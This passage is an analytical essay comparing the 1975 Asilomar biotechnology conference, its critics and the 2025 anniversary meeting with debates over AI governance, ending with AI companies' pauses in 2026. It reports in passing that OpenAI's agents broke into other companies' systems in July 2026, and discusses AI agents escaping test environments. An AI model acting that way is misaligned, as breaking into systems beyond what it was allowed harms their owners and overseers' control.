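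The fullest version of the reasoning is in the essay that Hurlbut wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for Issues in Science and Technology. With the points that Parthasarathy, Taylor and Dewsbury add, it runs as follows:

1. Experts choose which risks to discuss, and they choose the ones they know best. In 1975 this was the accidental escape of an organism from a laboratory.
2. Because those risks are technical, only experts seem qualified to judge them, and everyone else has to accept their account.
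3. Other matters, such as who will own the technology and who will benefit, come to seem "outside the scope of regulation", in Parthasarathy's words.
4. When people raise those matters later, experts assume that they have not understood the science.
5. By then the technology is already in use, so the public can only react to it. Experts take the reaction as proof that they were right not to involve the public earlier.

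The argument depends heavily on the first step, because leaving other people out would do less damage if experts always chose the right risks to consider. Jasanoff and her colleagues cite genetically modified crops as evidence that experts do not. The participants in 1975 did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess or manage the risks reliably. When companies later sold modified crops, protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, and activists sued to make American regulators produce the environmental impact statements that the law required. Jasanoff and her colleagues interpret these actions as citizens reopening the questions that the scientists had closed.

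This is good evidence that the omitted questions mattered to people, but it does not show that a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented the conflict, which was over products that did not exist then. Maxine Singer had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that agricultural scientists should have held their own Asilomar.

Jasanoff and her colleagues want more than a wider range of participants. They criticise citizen juries and consensus panels that meet once to discuss an agenda written by somebody else. They prefer a method that the US National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which experts and citizens repeatedly reconsider which risks to study. They also want societies to be able to refuse a technology. As an example, they cite Germany's national Ethics Council, which in 2011 considered the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members wanted to ban it, and the majority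 of 13 would allow it only under strict conditions. The German Parliament followed the majority's position.

The objection applies to halting research as well as to allowing it. Taylor and Dewsbury point out that the scientists who proposed the 2015 moratorium on heritable genome editing acted in the name of the public good but on their own authority. People with life-threatening genetic diseases, who might have gained from the research, joined the discussion only afterwards. If a few researchers or chief executives agreed to pause AI, the same objection would apply, even if people who fear the technology welcomed the pause.

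### A lawyer's account of the conference

Roger Dworkin, the law professor whose talk on liability had frightened the scientists in 1975, made many of these criticisms long before genome editing. *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) draws on what he saw at the conference. He reported that the programme set aside only a short period on Monday afternoon and the Wednesday night session for policy questions. When participants raised such questions at other times, they were ignored or ruled out of order. Lawyers were the only policy experts there, and scientists outnumbered them by about 35 to one.

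He also noticed that nobody discussed whether to do recombinant DNA research at all. He thought the question would have been meaningless by then, because the technique already existed and had excited people. He concluded that a meeting of experts could moderate a decision already made in practice, but would usually come too late to do more. This is a serious problem for anyone proposing an Asilomar for AI in 2026, because companies have been selling the technology for years.

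Dworkin's account also corrects the critics on some points. Jasanoff and her colleagues describe a meeting dominated by Americans, with "a sprinkling of representatives from Europe", but Dworkin counted 82 American scientists and 52 foreign ones. Taylor and Dewsbury write that the organisers deliberately excluded non-experts, which is broadly true of the public. But the organisers invited their strongest scientific opponents, who stayed away. The genetic engineering group of Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter instead, accusing the "molecular biology community" of usurping the decision and calling for the public to take part directly.

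Dworkin thought the boycott made sense because dissenters who attended and lost would have lent moral authority to a statement they opposed. Staying away left them free to keep criticising it, but it also made biologists look more united than they were.

He objected that scientists who write their own rules look like "foxes sent to guard the chicken coop", and cannot prove otherwise even when they have acted fairly. He refused to call the conference a moral failure, because the organisers had risked their colleagues' anger and opened their work to scrutiny. His objection is stronger than an accusation of bad faith because it would apply even to AI researchers with the best intentions.

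### Stilgoe and Maynard on AI

Within a year of the 2017 AI conference at Asilomar, two scholars of innovation, Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, had compared it with the 1975 conference there, according to InsideHook. That November, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 conference, interviewed both men for a podcast episode, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). The questions listed for the episode included how the public could have a say in its future as technology companies grew more powerful. The institute was therefore willing to hear the objection, although interviewing two academics does not give the public a say.

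Stilgoe returned to 1975 in a later article on AI regulation, *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, stressing that the researchers and innovators whom the principles would govern had also set the agenda. His point matters for organising meetings, because inviting more people helps little if the organisers have already chosen the important questions. The 2017 organisers had drafted their principles before the conference, though attendees could rewrite them and propose new ones.

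The biologists of 1975 and the AI researchers of 2017 both kept control of the agenda. The biologists had to follow the rules they wrote, but the AI researchers' principles were not binding on anyone.

### Blue and Hogan's three claims

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan apply the objection to AI at greater length. They argue that the 2017 conference, its principles and the 2023 pause letter together set an agenda, limited public participation and strengthened industry's control. Their evidence supports the claim about public participation much better than the other two.

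Blue and Hogan believe that the Future of Life Institute used the process to promote longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's distant future should be a priority today. They point to speakers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and to the principles' promise of benefits "in decades and centuries ahead". They say discussing possible catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, including surveillance, racism, sexism and damage to the environment.

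The organisers gave superintelligence a prominent place, but only five of the 23 principles concern longer-term issues. Blue and Hogan themselves criticise the principle on personal data because it covers data that users generate but not data that others collect about them. This criticism is reasonable, but it also shows that the organisers had not ignored present-day problems.

It is also hard to show that the principles changed what other people discussed. Blue and Hogan note that company leaders and researchers warned of extinction in May 2023, but those warnings may have had other causes, such as the rapid improvement of AI systems. When Stuart Russell listed principles that regulators had built on, he left out the Asilomar ones. Blue and Hogan also link longtermism to eugenics, but they say a detailed discussion is beyond the scope of their paper, so readers cannot judge that charge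 from the evidence in it.

Blue and Hogan's division between known harms and "abstract and largely unknown future dangers" no longer covers every case, because the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were neither a distant danger nor one of the social harms they listed.

The institute chose the guests in 2017, and people outside the conference had no part in writing the principles. Blue and Hogan argue that nobody represented the groups that AI already harms most, and they name several leading critics of the AI industry who were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini.

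They get some details wrong. They put the attendance at more than 1,000 and say that all the talks are public, which weakens their own case by making the conference sound larger and more open than it was. They strengthen their case incorrectly by listing the Distributed AI Research Institute among the missing organisations, since Gebru did not found it until 2021. They also do not mention that Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union sent speakers. These groups could raise some of the public's concerns, although the public had not chosen them to do so.

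California's endorsement of the principles in 2018 is better evidence for this claim than anything in Blue and Hogan's paper. The state's legislators adopted a text from a private meeting when they could have held hearings on what Californians wanted from AI and written their own principles. This is close to the deference that Hurlbut described, though the resolution did not prevent a more open discussion later.

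Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded scientists of 1975 with the wealthy people and technology organisations behind the 2017 conference. They quote Paul Berg's warning, in a 2008 essay, that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". In the same passage, Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the wider public as early as possible. His warning applies at least as well to AI in 2026, when companies lead the research.

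People with a financial interest in AI took part, but this does not show that the process gave them more control. Blue and Hogan's other main example is Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. It suggests that principles may do little to restrain a company, but not that the Asilomar principles helped Google. To establish their claim, Blue and Hogan would need a case in which lawmakers dropped or weakened a rule because of the principles.

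The 2023 letter doesn't fit the critics' argument well because, as they acknowledge, a pause conflicts with the industry's pursuit of profit. Their criticism of the letter's language is stronger, since the hope of giving society "a chance to adapt" to AI suggests that society can only adapt.

### The Cambridge review board of 1976

Critics who want a better precedent often cite Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976, a year after the conference, residents there argued over whether the city should let Harvard build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The mayor feared a plague. Scientists campaigned on both sides, and some went to farmers' markets to show people that their work was safe.

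Observer (2026) describes how the city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members were residents and not specialists in the subject. They included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. The board held hearings over several months, where it questioned and debated the evidence. It decided that the research could go ahead under safeguards very similar to those the scientists had recommended in 1975.

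Like the Cambridge board, the biologists at Asilomar had heard evidence, argued and approved safeguards. But it matters to critics that the board's members would have to live near the laboratory and that their careers did not depend on the research. The board could consider refusing the research, whereas Dworkin heard nobody at Asilomar suggest that.

The Observer essay recommends the board as a model for AI. It proposes citizens' assemblies in town halls and libraries. It cites Ireland, which used such assemblies to break long deadlocks over abortion and same-sex marriage, and Taiwan, which has used digital platforms to involve people in technology policy. Engineers would still supply expertise but would not decide alone.

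The essay overstates the board's effect when it credits clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. Companies may well have valued knowing the rules, but they also had Harvard and MIT nearby. A fair test would compare Cambridge with a similar university city that had no such board. Still, the board's record makes it hard to argue that public involvement must drive an industry away.

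A city is also better placed to govern a laboratory than an AI model. Cambridge could decide what Harvard built within its boundaries, and the people most at risk from an escaped organism lived nearby. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others. A town might refuse permission for a data centre, but its residents would still use and be affected by models trained elsewhere. Ireland's assemblies had an advantage similar to the Cambridge board's, because they advised a state that could change the relevant laws.

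### Oversight that continues

In "We've Been Here Before", their chapter in the book edited by Jamieson and colleagues, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser look for precedents beyond one successful meeting or board.

They discuss the biotechnology safeguards of the 1970s alongside early nuclear weapons and a century of forensic technology, treating the 1975 conference as one part of a longer history of managing risky technologies. The forensic example is useful because courts and the criminal justice system, not just scientists, had to oversee how people used the technology. An AI system that performs well in a laboratory may likewise cause trouble once police officers or employers rely on it. They call for "ongoing" democratic oversight, and that word matters because people at a conference held before a technology is in use cannot discover all the problems its use will bring.

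In the same book, Parthasarathy applies her earlier criticism to AI. She and Jared Katzman, a doctoral student at Michigan, argue that many attempts to make AI fairer fall short because they leave power with a handful of companies and undervalue what people without technical training can contribute. They want regulators to seek partnerships with marginalised communities. A regulator who did this would ask those communities what was wrong before deciding which faults to measure, and so would avoid the first step in the 2015 argument.

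The book also shows how hard it is for critics to avoid the format they criticise. Parthasarathy and Kaiser both signed the Sunnylands statement on AI in science, which came out of two meetings of invited experts. They presumably thought it better to argue for public engagement as participants, and the statement does recommend it, although the public did not help to write that recommendation.

### Replies to the objection

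Defenders of the 1975 conference can answer that some questions need experts. Few citizens could have judged whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* would survive in a sewer, and even the biologists were sometimes wrong about it. In the article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Alexander Capron accepted that experts can clarify the issues but thought policy should come from a more democratic process.

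Capron's division of labour is sensible, but someone still has to decide which questions are technical. Engineers can judge whether an AI agent can escape from a test environment, but they shouldn't be the ones to decide how great a chance of escape the company may impose on other internet users, who would be harmed by an escape and may value the research less. The biologists answered both kinds of question at once in their table of containment levels, since they could call a safeguard strict enough only by some standard of acceptable risk.

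A second defence is that the organisers earned public trust by letting journalists watch the participants disagree. Companies that want people to trust an agreement to slow down could learn from this.

But people who read about a meeting in the newspaper cannot change its agenda. *Trust in Science*, an article on the proposed ban on heritable genome editing, treats the earlier moratorium as a way of building trust, and quotes Berg's admission that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". If so, they wanted the public's trust partly to keep the public from making the decisions. Jasanoff and her colleagues add that trust took years to develop, and that the NIH had to put public representatives on its advisory committee after the conference.

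In a discussion of bird-flu research summarised by the National Academies, the historian Daniel Kevles said that the scientists had acted responsibly in the 1970s and that public involvement had also been critical. His view fits the evidence better than a story of heroic scientists or of a closed elite, because the scientists raised the alarm and outsiders then held them accountable for their rules.

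The Cambridge board gives defenders of the Asilomar model their most interesting reply. Its members, who included a nurse, a nun and an engineer, spent months on the question and arrived at much the same safeguards as the biologists, so perhaps the biologists had judged the public interest correctly. The result does support the defenders, but it is also evidence against the view that ordinary people would panic or fail to follow the science.

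The board's agreement with the scientists cannot show that the board was unnecessary, because nobody knew beforehand what it would decide. The members may have agreed partly because they were judging safeguards that scientists had already worked out. Citizens do not always agree with experts. Taylor and Dewsbury describe a plan to release genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys to control disease. The US Food and Drug Administration received 2,641 public comments, most hostile, but still supported the plan in August 2016. That November, 58% of voters across the Keys backed it in a non-binding poll, but 65% of those in the proposed release area opposed it, and local officials decided not to go ahead.

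The Florida officials had to choose between two groups of voters, and neither the scientists' model nor the Cambridge one includes a rule for deciding which to follow. An AI company would face a harder choice of this kind, because its workers, its customers and the people whose jobs or computers are at risk may live in different countries and have no common body in which to vote.

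## The 2025 Spirit of Asilomar meeting

About 300 people attended "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" from 23 to 26 February 2025, on the same grounds as the 1975 conference and in its fiftieth anniversary year. Luis Campos of Rice University and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, convened the meeting with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. The organisers tried to address decades of complaints about the 1975 conference's closed guest list and narrow agenda. AI was one of the five themes, so participants had a chance to work out what the biologists' methods might offer people who build AI systems.

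### A wider guest list and agenda

In the opening address in which he set out the three accounts of 1975, Campos described the gathering as an effort to grapple with "challenges and criticisms" of the original, Cernea Clark reports. The organisers changed who came, what they discussed and how they reached a result:

| | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 155, mostly molecular biologists, with some lawyers and journalists | About 300, including social scientists, officials, business people, artists and campaigners |
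| Places | Nobody from China or the Global South | 25 countries on six continents |
| Subjects | The laboratory hazards of one technique | Five themes, including biological weapons |
| Result | One statement, approved by show of hands | 27 entreaties, each with its own supporters |

The number of countries comes from Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a blog post comparing the two meetings. Most of the other contrasts come from Cobb, who took part in the 2025 meeting and has written a history of genetic engineering.

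The five themes were:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons;
- AI and biotechnology;
- synthetic cells, which scientists build from biological and artificial parts;
- engineered organisms meant for use outside the laboratory;
- the future of biotechnology, including who controls it and who benefits.

The organisers also recruited a group of early-career "Next Generation Leaders". Kosmehl (2025), a member of the group, puts its size at 50 in a critical account, *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*. Cernea Clark and Margaret Karembu, the director of ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes crop biotechnology in Africa, both give 60. That figure is more likely, because Cobb's estimate of a fifth of the attendees also comes to about 60. Members helped to organise the meeting and run discussions. In their opening statement they said their work would take "years to kick start, decades to implement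 and forever to maintain".

Three people connected with the 1975 meeting shared their memories at a round table: Janet Mertz, whose planned experiment had started the dispute; Stanley Cohen, who had voted against the final statement; and the journalist Michael Rogers. An artist's installation played the recently released tapes of the biologists' debates in the converted chapel where they had argued.

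### How the participants produced 27 entreaties

The organisers had no single statement to put to a vote. Cobb writes that it soon became clear that the participants could not agree even on one position document for each theme. They followed a looser procedure:

1. Participants joined working groups within the five themes and could move between them. Mixed sessions, called "recombinations", brought the themes together, and plenary sessions heard reports on progress.
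2. The groups produced nearly 30 outline statements.
3. After the meeting, participants spent about three months drafting, revising and evaluating the texts, partly through online discussion.
4. Each participant decided which texts, if any, to support by name, as an author or as an endorser.
5. The organisers published and archived every text with at least 30 names, about 10% of the attendees.

Campos announced on 2 June that 27 entreaties had qualified, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The groups had begun with nearly 30 outlines, so the threshold can have excluded very few. The organisers chose the unusual word "entreaty" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail.

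The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 had used a 90% threshold, which favoured general statements. The 10% rule let a small group publish something detailed or contentious, but it also made publication weak evidence of what the meeting as a whole believed. An entreaty could appear even if 270 of the 300 participants had rejected it or never read it.

The results vary widely in subject and ambition. Some of the descriptions below come from Bossu's *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (2025), a hostile review for Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors genetically modified organisms. The last description comes from Kong's *On Trust* (2025), one of the entreaties.

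| Subject | What the supporters propose | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| AI and biotechnology | Safeguards in AI tools, screening of orders for biological molecules, and graded access | Rice University |
| Biological weapons | A renewed stand against developing, stockpiling or using them | Rice University |
| Release of engineered organisms | A common set of factors for judging the hazards of very different organisms | Rice University |
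| Experiments too dangerous to do | "Red lines" that scientists will not cross | Bossu |
| Human genetic modification | An international debate | Bossu |
| Genetic engineering for conservation (two entreaties) | The arguments on each side, with a hope that cooperation will overcome the differences | Cobb |
| Trust | Trust as the thing the field needs most | Kong |

### The AI entreaty

Cobb considered the entreaty on AI, "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology", the most detailed of the 27. Yana Bromberg, Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman, the three chairs of the AI theme, led the drafting. More than 100 researchers endorsed it, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). That is about a third of the number who attended and more than three times the threshold.

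Its supporters expect AI to speed up useful discoveries in biology, but they also warn that it could make accidents more likely and help people develop biological weapons. They suggest four main measures:

- New AI applications should have built-in safeguards that make their outputs easier to trace and less likely to be harmful.
- Screening should detect dangerous molecules and organisms that somebody has designed with AI, as well as those already known.
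- A confidential system should log orders for made-to-order biological molecules, using "selective revelation", which means disclosing details only when there is a reason to.
- A tiered system of "data access levels" should sort AI models by the risk they pose. Watermarks, encryption, checks on users' credentials and a warning system for suspicious users would supplement it.

None of these measures binds the people who endorsed them. The first would apply mainly to developers of AI tools, and the second and third to companies that make DNA and other molecules to order. The fourth would need someone with authority over data or models. Cobb thought the appeals on specific technologies were implicitly addressed to leading scientists, funding agencies and governments.

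The access levels are the most direct attempt at any of the Asilomar meetings to apply the biologists' method to AI. The entreaty models them on the biosafety levels that developed out of the 1975 conference. The approach is plausible in this area because biology already has a rough scale of danger. People know that some viruses can cause pandemics, so they can identify the data and models that might help someone make a virus more transmissible. Stuart Russell had found no comparable criterion for AI systems in general.

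Participants also discussed the case of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left known human viruses out of its training data, but within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online. The case shows how hard it would be to contain a model, since anyone able to download and retrain one can undo this kind of safeguard. A copied model also still works outside the lab that made it, unlike the biologists' weakened bacteria, which die. Rice University's report concludes that built-in safety is "bound to fail" without shared, enforceable rules, but one case cannot prove that, and the report does not mention how well the altered model worked.

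A year after the meeting, Bloomfield and colleagues made the call for access controls more precise. They proposed that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, leave almost all other biological data open, and regularly reassess the restrictions. Four of the twelve authors had joined the entreaty. The plan shares two strengths with the 1974 and 1975 documents. It covers only a small part of the field, and people can revise it as they learn more.

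### A tool for biologists, without the frontier companies

The AI sessions considered how AI changes the risks and benefits of biology. Karembu, who sat in on one, recalls a discussion of models trained on natural DNA that could generate sequences with possibly new functions. Participants wanted to know who would own and control the next generation of these models, and were unsure what risks, if any, the new sequences carried. Another group agreed that regulators should treat each stage of development separately, from data access through algorithm design and molecule production to use.

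These questions are about biotechnology, not whether an AI agent might escape from a test environment or how fast companies should train more capable general systems. Nobody in the published accounts proposed a separate Asilomar for AI, so the meeting is poor evidence that AI as a whole has had one.

Interest in the AI theme may also have been weaker than the long entreaty suggests. Kosmehl reports that only two of the four planned working groups on AI met. Rice University also names two, one on governance and risk and the other on access to data. According to Kosmehl, some participants thought AI was hype, while others already used it but worried that "bad actors" might abuse their tools. Some saw no new risks, and a few opposed any regulation.

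Rice University, Cobb, Kosmehl and Bossu do not mention anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The only AI company they name is Atomic AI, which uses AI to discover medicines. Its chief executive, Raphael Townshend, helped to lead the group on access to data. Someone from a frontier company could have gone unnoticed among the 300 people there, but there is no sign that the companies played a part. In 1975, by contrast, the scientists who wrote the rules included many whose own experiments the rules would restrict.

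The AI chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI were among those who later signed a public letter urging Congress to require safeguards for synthetic DNA, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They were asking for rules on a product that other companies sell, which would burden an AI developer much less than a limit on its own training.

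### Mirror life and the best time to decide

Mint contrasted AI with mirror life, a danger the participants could discuss before anyone was able to create it. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who had called for a halt two months earlier, told Michigan Public that they would be talking about "safeguarding technologies that barely exist right now". This differed from the 1975 meeting, where Katja Grace found that the biologists dealt mainly with immediate risks.

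The participants did not reach a joint decision. According to Cobb, they asked whether to seek a ban or responsible use, who should decide, and how to enforce the decision. Kong had thought the meeting might produce an agreement to forgo research on mirror organisms, but the working groups had not finished their texts when people left. Supporters of one entreaty rejected the idea that mirror life was inevitable. The MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* lists mirror life among the subjects of the entreaties that Esvelt, a biologist at the lab, contributed to.

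Slides published by the National Academies call the discussion "productive" and list further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. Kosmehl, however, felt that the real debate had taken place before the conference, and that optimism about other biotechnology overshadowed the discussion. Both views could be right, since the leading scientists had already published their warning but the meeting may still have helped them plan the next steps.

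Cobb concluded from the case of mirror life that people need to debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality. He thought it was already too late to do much about AI, which he compared to "digital asbestos". His evidence does not justify that much pessimism, since governments imposed strict safety rules on aviation and pharmaceuticals, two of Russell's precedents, after both had become businesses. Still, Cobb's point helps explain why scientists could propose giving up mirror life altogether, while AI company leaders in 2026 spoke only of slowing down.

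### Complaints about who took part

The meeting drew protests before participants had drafted any entreaties. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement, signed by 49 organisations and 41 individuals, that rejected the event as a "closed-door" gathering of screened participants "geared towards those who stand to gain". GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food and signed the statement, says that several scientists critical of biotechnology applied to attend but did not get in.

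The organisers chose who came, so the complaint about screening is fair. Calling the meeting "closed-door" is less fair if it suggests secrecy, because Cobb saw journalists from Science, Nature, The Economist, The New York Times and The New Yorker. He also met critics of biotechnology from Europe and the United States. Kosmehl, herself a critic from the campaign group Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant.

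She found the range of opinion narrower than the guest list implied. She writes that most participants worked in biotechnology and had trained in the United States, even if they came from elsewhere. She also says that people from the Global South had no part in organising or structuring the working groups. This needs correcting, because Karembu chaired a group on communication and community, although she was one of only a few Africans there. Wasim Sajjad, a researcher from Pakistan, wrote a short primer on biological weapons and helped to define "red lines" for research, according to Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"*. These examples don't show that people from poorer countries had equal influence, but they do show that some took an active part in the meeting.

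The sharpest disagreement was about trust. Kosmehl thought the participants worried mainly about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology, and that some sessions turned into public relations planning. In her view, nobody asked why people had lost trust, and she suspected that scientists wanted it back without having to change their work. Kong also noticed the focus on public trust, but welcomed it as a "deeper, more powerful insight" than any ban or recommendation.

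She goes too far in suggesting that they neglected safety. Cobb describes several hours spent on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this and was told it did not. Kosmehl followed the same subject and objected when someone suggested on the last day that the participants drop the word "safety" from the name of their proposed framework so that it could also reflect benefits. She did have reason to worry about how the participants would describe the risks.

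The 10% rule made dissent easier than it had been in 1975, when opponents who attended risked lending authority to a statement they disliked. In 2025 opponents could decline to sign, or find 29 other people and publish their own entreaty. But if few critics attended, as Kosmehl's account suggests, they would have had trouble finding even 29 others.

Michael Imperiale, a chair of the AI theme, doubted that a meeting like the original could happen again. He told Michigan Public that gathering the experts had been completely appropriate in 1975, when a "very tiny number of people" did this kind of work. Since then the tools had become cheap and widely available, the stakes had risen, and he no longer believed that only researchers should have a say. He still went on to lead the drafting of the AI entreaty and help write the 2026 proposal on pathogen data. He seems to have thought that experts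 could still recommend rules but could no longer control the work by agreeing among themselves.

### Requests without promises

Bossu concluded that the absence of a joint statement was not an "admission of failure", because it suited a rush forward dominated by economic interests. She regretted that nobody proposed a new moratorium, as biologists had in the 1970s, and thought the participants had accepted the technologies without questioning whether they should exist. Cobb was more forgiving and wrote that the 1975 conference had one limited aim that a vote could settle, whereas the entreaties covered far more and were "beginnings, not conclusions". Jonathan Silberg, a Rice biologist who took part, called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race".

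The blog Making Science Public offers a more exact criticism, based on the philosophical study of how people use words to perform actions. It argues that the scientists in 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into official guidelines. An entreaty asks other people to act, so its supporters have promised nothing that a regulator could ratify. It is also harder to hold 27 separate groups to account than one.

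A promise does differ from a request, and even the entreaty on red lines, which sounds most like a promise, leaves those lines for someone to define later. But the blog exaggerates how much the wording mattered to the NIH. The plainest promise came in the 1974 letter, and the NIH director had offered to act on that well before the conference. The agency could use the 1975 statement because it was detailed, and it could enforce the guidelines through its grants. A government could turn a detailed request into rules in the same way, and Bloomfield and colleagues have already begun to supply the detail.

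The 2025 participants had no funder ready to do this. The nearest equivalent was a workshop at Stanford the next day, where the Hoover Institution and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought together 50 scholars, officials and industry leaders to discuss the same themes. The OECD planned to use the discussions in its recommendations to member states, but it cannot withhold a laboratory's grant. The US government was cutting research funding as the participants met, which made it an unlikely partner.

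Participants in 2025 also had less to fear from outside regulation than the biologists of 1975. Kosmehl thought the new US government was unlikely to regulate biotechnology much, and one scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". This fits the view that a credible threat of regulation helped produce the 1975 agreement, but cannot confirm it, because the 2025 meeting also covered many more subjects and had no moratorium to lift.

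### Changes to the story of 1975

Many of the writers who retold the events of 1975 for the anniversary improved on the usual version. Cernea Clark puts the moratorium before the conference and gives its purpose correctly. Bossu and Making Science Public both explain that the conference lifted the moratorium, which even some official histories get backwards. Cobb tells general readers about the patent application, and adds that members of the Soviet delegation in 1975 were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Weapons were on the agenda in 2025, an admission that the first conference had left out something important.

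Some accounts connected with the 2025 meeting repeated old simplifications. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, John Marken, who helped run the theme on organisms outside the laboratory, refers to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research as if it had covered the whole field. Rice University says the original meeting did not address weapons because people thought a recent treaty had largely settled the matter, but the biologists' working group on plasmids had warned about military uses. Neither Rice University nor Cernea Clark mentions the NIH's power over grants, so their readers may give too much credit to self-governance.

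Critics of the conference made mistakes too. Bossu claims that the biologists mainly feared biological weapons, but Robert Pollack's call to Paul Berg was about cancer. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an article on the conference and the Biological Weapons Convention, combines two of the accounts that Campos distinguished. It praises both events for setting norms on risky research, and adds that the fears of dangerous new microbes appear to have been "greatly overstated".

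Some subjects still received little attention despite the broader agenda. Cobb heard no debate about human genetic engineering, which the 1975 meeting had excluded but nobody had forbidden in 2025. He also heard no real discussion of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had specifically highlighted them. Few people criticised the biotechnology industry directly. When one participant suggested refusing money from the US military's research agency, Kosmehl recalls polite laughter and the reply, "Then we wouldn't have any projects left."

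## What the comparison led people to expect

The participants in the 2025 meeting asked other people to act and could only hope that they would. The usual story of 1975 gives more reason for hope. In that story, scientists warned the public about their own work, their rivals stopped too, one conference wrote the rules, and a government agency adopted them. People who know it may expect AI researchers, companies and governments to do the same. Few writers have predicted this outright, and most have only recommended the biologists' example or taken encouragement from it. But the events of 2023 to 2026 provide a rough test of all four expectations.

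### A warning from inside the field

Michael Rogers saw the 2023 pause letter as the second warning of its kind, after the biologists' letter, which had been described as "a first in the history of science".

Most of the prominent people who signed the pause letter worked outside the leading companies, but in 2026 the companies' own staff spoke out. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote, in a post viewed more than 172 million times, that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace a few days later.

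Insiders did raise the alarm, but they were not the first. Watchdogs had been urging the industry to slow down for years, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI). The biologists had also written their letter before any accident, whereas Coxon resigned after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems.

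Paul Berg believed that the biologists' warning was credible because they had every incentive to keep quiet. The AI leaders got a more mixed reception. The Financial Times told its readers to listen to them because they had been competing so hard. National Review was "skeptical" and suspected that Amodei and Sam Altman would benefit if the government were "to entrench them as virtual utilities". President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax". A chief executive's warning is harder to interpret than a university biologist's, because regulation could either hurt the executive's company or protect it from smaller rivals.

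### A halt that rivals would keep

The summary of Nick Fountain's Planet Money report said the biologists had "solved a similar conundrum" to the one AI companies faced in 2026. The comparison suggests that rivals can agree to stop and then keep their word.

No general halt followed the 2023 letter. Companies went on to train models that Amodei considered far more capable than those of 2023. This is little evidence of whether AI companies would keep an agreement to stop, because they had not reached one.

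In August 2026, after the July break-ins, the technology writer Siegler compared the mood to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler, 2026). He acknowledged that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. They also had no equivalent of race officials to penalise a company that moved ahead of the others.

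OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back some of their own work, but each acted separately:

| Restraint | Who took part | What stopped | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of July 1974 | Laboratories in many countries | Two types of experiment, for about seven months | To assess possible hazards |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
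| Anthropic's delay, announced in November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic's waiting rule, announced in November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable, for 14 days | To slow the use of AI in building its successors |

Altman had blamed an earlier pause in training on the July incident, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", in a passage copied to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

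Anthropic continued smaller-scale experiments during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also continued to release products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and that two more models followed on 9 November. OpenAI also released new versions of its Astra and Sol models that month, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

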